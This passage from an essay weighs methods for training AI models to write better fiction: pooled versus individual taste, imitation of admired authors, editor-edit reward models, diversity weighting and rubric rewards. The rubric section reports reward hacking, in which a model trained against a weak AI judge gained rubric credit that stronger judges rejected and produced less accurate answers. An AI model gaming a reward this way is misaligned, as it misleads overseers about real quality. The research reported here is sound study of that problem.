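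Avoiding whatever some evaluators strongly reject makes sense for dangerous advice, but for fiction it would favour Z. A developer of a writing model should use the range to find where readers disagree, and then model each group separately.

### Gwern's objection and shared faults

People often suggest improving models' prose by hiring better raters, such as professional editors. The essayist Gwern objects that developers would still be averaging tastes, just those of different people. Because tastes differ, a model trained towards one pooled score may suit nobody. *Generative AI mode collapse* adds that developers tend to overlook the loss of variety because each answer looks polished and the loss shows only across many answers.

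Choosing stories by pooled taste helps an individual reader, but it falls further short of choosing by her own taste as the number of candidates grows. Suppose shared taste accounts for 10 per cent of the variation in her ratings, private taste for 40 per cent and noise for the rest, and all three follow bell curves. If the best of ten stories is chosen by shared taste, she will rate it about 0.5 standard deviations above her average, compared with 1.1 if it is chosen by her own taste, shared and private combined. For the best of 10,000 stories, the figures are 1.2 and 2.7.

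The best reply to Gwern is that readers with different tastes still share some dislikes. Readers who love X and readers who love Y would presumably both object to a story that contradicts itself by accident, or to getting the same opening line every evening. One pooled score can help remove such faults without favouring either group. But a developer has to find out which faults both groups dislike, and cliché may not be one of them.

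### Training on admired authors' books

The evidence about cliché comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They hired 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words, and gave the same task to three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. The writers preferred the AI's writing about a quarter of the time, and the general readers about 57 per cent of the time.

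The more confident an AI detector was that a machine had produced an excerpt, the less the trained writers liked it. Clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of this relationship. The general readers did not mark down excerpts that the detector identified as machine-written. A developer who penalises cliché may therefore serve trained readers more than the public.

Next, the researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copies to turn the descriptions back into the original prose. This training did not use raters' choices between outputs. The trained writers now preferred the AI excerpts 58 per cent of the time, and the general readers 70 per cent. Agreement was 0.67 among the writers and 0.12 among the general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance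 and 1 is perfect agreement. The writers' verdicts are clearly more repeatable, but that may be because they trained in similar programmes.

The proxy here is closeness to the prose of admired authors. Treating it as a guide to quality assumes that these authors deserve their reputations, which fits both realism and the view that quality is what qualified judges would approve. A sceptic could use the same method for a reader who loves one of the authors. The task was narrower than writing a story, because the instructions specified each excerpt's content in detail. Imitating existing authors also does little to help a model write well in a new way.

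### Learning from an editor's corrections

Reward models can also learn expert judgment from an editor's changes. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 AI-generated paragraphs that professional writers had edited, with scores from 1 to 10 for the versions before and after. They trained reward models on 1,000 of these pairs, treating the edited version as better. Edits have an advantage over ordinary comparisons, in which evaluators often have to choose between two bad passages.

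The best model averaged 74 per cent on five sets of comparisons, but 68 per cent without the set that paired human texts with AI ones. It scored 99.8 per cent on that set, where an AI detector scored 100. The model scored 67 per cent when both texts were by people, and 51 per cent, no better than guessing, on votes by ordinary chatbot users. No judge reached 60 per cent on those votes. For a model trained on professionals' edits, a low score on them is a failure only if the developer wanted it to predict the public's taste.

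Nine professional writers then ranked three versions of a passage: an AI model's first draft, a random AI edit of it, and whichever of 20 edits the reward model scored highest. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58 respectively, where 1 is best. When two versions' scores differed by half a point or less, a writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when the scores differed by more than three points. A developer could reasonably treat small differences in score as ties.

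This method treats quality as what qualified judges would approve, and uses what an editor would change as the proxy. An editor works on the paragraph in front of her, so her changes are weak evidence of whether the story was worth telling. The researchers also added 180 paragraphs by people so that their model would recognise excellent human prose. They based the scores for these on reputation rather than on anyone's reading of the paragraphs, giving 10 to every paragraph by an award-winning author and 7.5 to every one by a writing student published in a literary magazine.

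### Giving unusual stories more weight

Evaluators' typicality bias and the averaging of tastes can both make a model's stories alike. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) tried to counter this by weighting the comparisons used in training. They paired Reddit stories, treated the one with more upvotes as the winner, and weighted each pair by how much the winner differed from other stories for the same prompt. Suppose three stories about a dog on the moon are equally typical adventures and a fourth is about loneliness. The adventures get a weight of 0 and the lonely story a weight of 4, so the model learns only from pairs that the lonely story wins.

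Quality fell when training used at most four stories per prompt, perhaps because too many good stories had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced variety somewhat.

A small model trained on the full data scored close to GPT-4o on a reward model that predicted upvotes, and its stories varied in meaning about as much as people's did. Five of the researchers also compared summaries of sets of four stories without knowing which model had produced them. They chose the small model as having the best story 68 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for GPT-4o, and always found its set more diverse. Compared with the same model trained without the weights, it won on diversity by 62 per cent to 26, but its lead on quality was not statistically significant. Because the judges read only summaries, the comparison does not test the prose.

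The method uses upvotes as a proxy for quality and a numerical distance between texts as a proxy for variety. It assumes that a prompt has many good answers, which the sceptic can accept, as can a follower of Hume when the judges disagree. Neither proxy shows which reader would like which story.

A numerical distance can also miss the kinds of variety that readers notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* finds that even models trained to preserve diversity converge on similar emotional arcs and types of opening. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) follows one family of models through four stages of training and reports that the later stages narrow the themes, feelings and style of the models' fiction. But *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference training increased variety of meaning when the measure counted quality as well as difference,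 and that it also made vocabulary more varied in creative writing. These results can be reconciled, because an untrained model's incoherent stories may differ greatly from one another without offering readers anything they want.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains a model on a varied collection of creative writing before using any rewards. The idea is that rewards work better on a model that can already write in many ways.

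### Rewards from a rubric

A rubric divides a verdict into separate items. In *Writer-R1* (2026), an AI judge marks each item, and the reward is the total marks divided by the maximum. A story that gets 3 out of 5 for restraint, 4 out of 5 for imagery and 9 out of 10 for coherence earns 16/20, or 0.8. One more mark for imagery adds as much to the reward as one more for restraint, whatever the story needs. Sibley's argument gives reason to doubt that any fixed weighting could work for all stories.

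In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics for answers to medical and scientific questions. They trained a model with a weak AI judge and checked its progress with three stronger ones. Early in the medical training, all three stronger judges rejected 39 per cent of the rubric items for which the model had newly gained credit, and later they rejected 65 per cent. With a better training judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

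Even with the better judge, the rubric caused problems. AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that compared whole answers without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Its gains came mostly on items about whether something was present. A fiction rubric with items for vivid images or sensory details would probably have a similar effect, because it is easier to gain marks by adding an image than by knowing what to leave out.

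Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to learn better rubrics from published writing in *Aligning Autoresearch*. AI judges preferred AI versions of academic paper sections to the human-written ones in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, and the AI versions scored higher every time under an ordinary rubric. The researchers' method repeatedly revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the human texts outscore the AI ones, then uses the resulting rubrics to train a writing model.

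For fiction, the researchers learned the rubrics from public-domain books by prize-winning authors and trained a model to continue stories from the middle of a scene. On a scale where the original author scores 10, the model improved from 2.8 to 8.2, and the best of the other models scored 6.8. In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred the trained model's continuation to the untrained model's in 19 of 20 cases. They noted that the untrained model resorted to poor similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth".

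The blind comparison is encouraging but small, and it did not include the original authors or the stronger models. The score of 8.2 comes from the same rubrics that the researchers used in training. With academic papers, their model scored 11.3 on the rubrics it had trained on, above the human authors' 10, but 9.6 on new ones. Scores on familiar rubrics therefore probably exaggerate the improvement.

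This method uses whatever distinguishes admired authors from current models as its proxy for quality. It assumes that those authors set the standard, much as Hume's judges do. Because it treats the human text as better in every pair, it cannot learn from pairs in which the model wrote the better continuation.

### How far to push a reward

Developers usually limit how far a model can drift from its starting point, but a strict limit is not always safer, because it can leave a poor writer much as it was. Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty for drifting when they trained story writers with AI judges. With the strongest penalty, the writer's rating from their reference model never rose above about 378. With a penalty one-fiftieth as strong, the rating reached at least 1,122.

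Another option is to stop training early. In the same experiments, writers trained by judges that reasoned before answering lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for writers trained by judges that answered at once. In the medical training with a weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that performance on an independent health test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's scores were highest at or near the end, so they did not show the decline.

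The developer therefore needs a separate check to decide when to stop training, and that check is also a proxy. She can limit training without taking a view of quality, but her choice of check depends on one. A developer who follows Hume would ask careful judges, while a sceptic would ask the readers she has decided to serve.

### Choices that do not depend on the answer

On all three views, a developer should record who made each choice, how strongly they preferred it and whether they had read the story before. A realist needs this information to estimate errors, a follower of Hume needs it to identify qualified judges, and a sceptic needs it to separate tastes. If the developer keeps only the pooled votes, nobody can recover it later.

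Second readings are also worth paying for, as are verdicts from people who have read ten or twenty stories by the same model. A realist will expect these judgments to contain fewer mistakes, and a follower of Hume will think they are made under better conditions. A sceptic can value them simply because they show whether people will still enjoy the model's stories next month. Judges should sometimes compare whole sets of stories so that they notice repeated openings.

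All three views also support removing faults that nearly every reader rejects once someone points them out, and stopping training when people whose choices were not used in it begin to like the stories less. Keeping several styles is sensible too. A sceptic will want them for different readers, and a follower of Hume will want them wherever good judges disagree. Even a realist who thinks one style is best should hesitate to drop the others based on the judgments of raters she knows are fallible.

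Other choices depend on which view is right. Treating a minority's votes as noise is reasonable if the minority has made a mistake, but not if it has a different taste. Letting professional writers overrule the public makes sense if the professionals are better judges of quality. Someone who doubts that quality is a fact would need another reason, such as that the model is for professional writers.

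The views differ most on personalisation. A sceptic thinks a model should learn each reader's taste. A realist may worry that this will reinforce readers' mistakes. A follower of Hume can accept personalisation for choices like the one between Ovid and Tacitus, where good judges can differ without being at fault, but would not count a reader's liking for a bad book as evidence that the book is good.

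A developer could follow any of the three views and still build a model that writes both coat passages well. The views differ on what the model should say when a user asks which passage is better.
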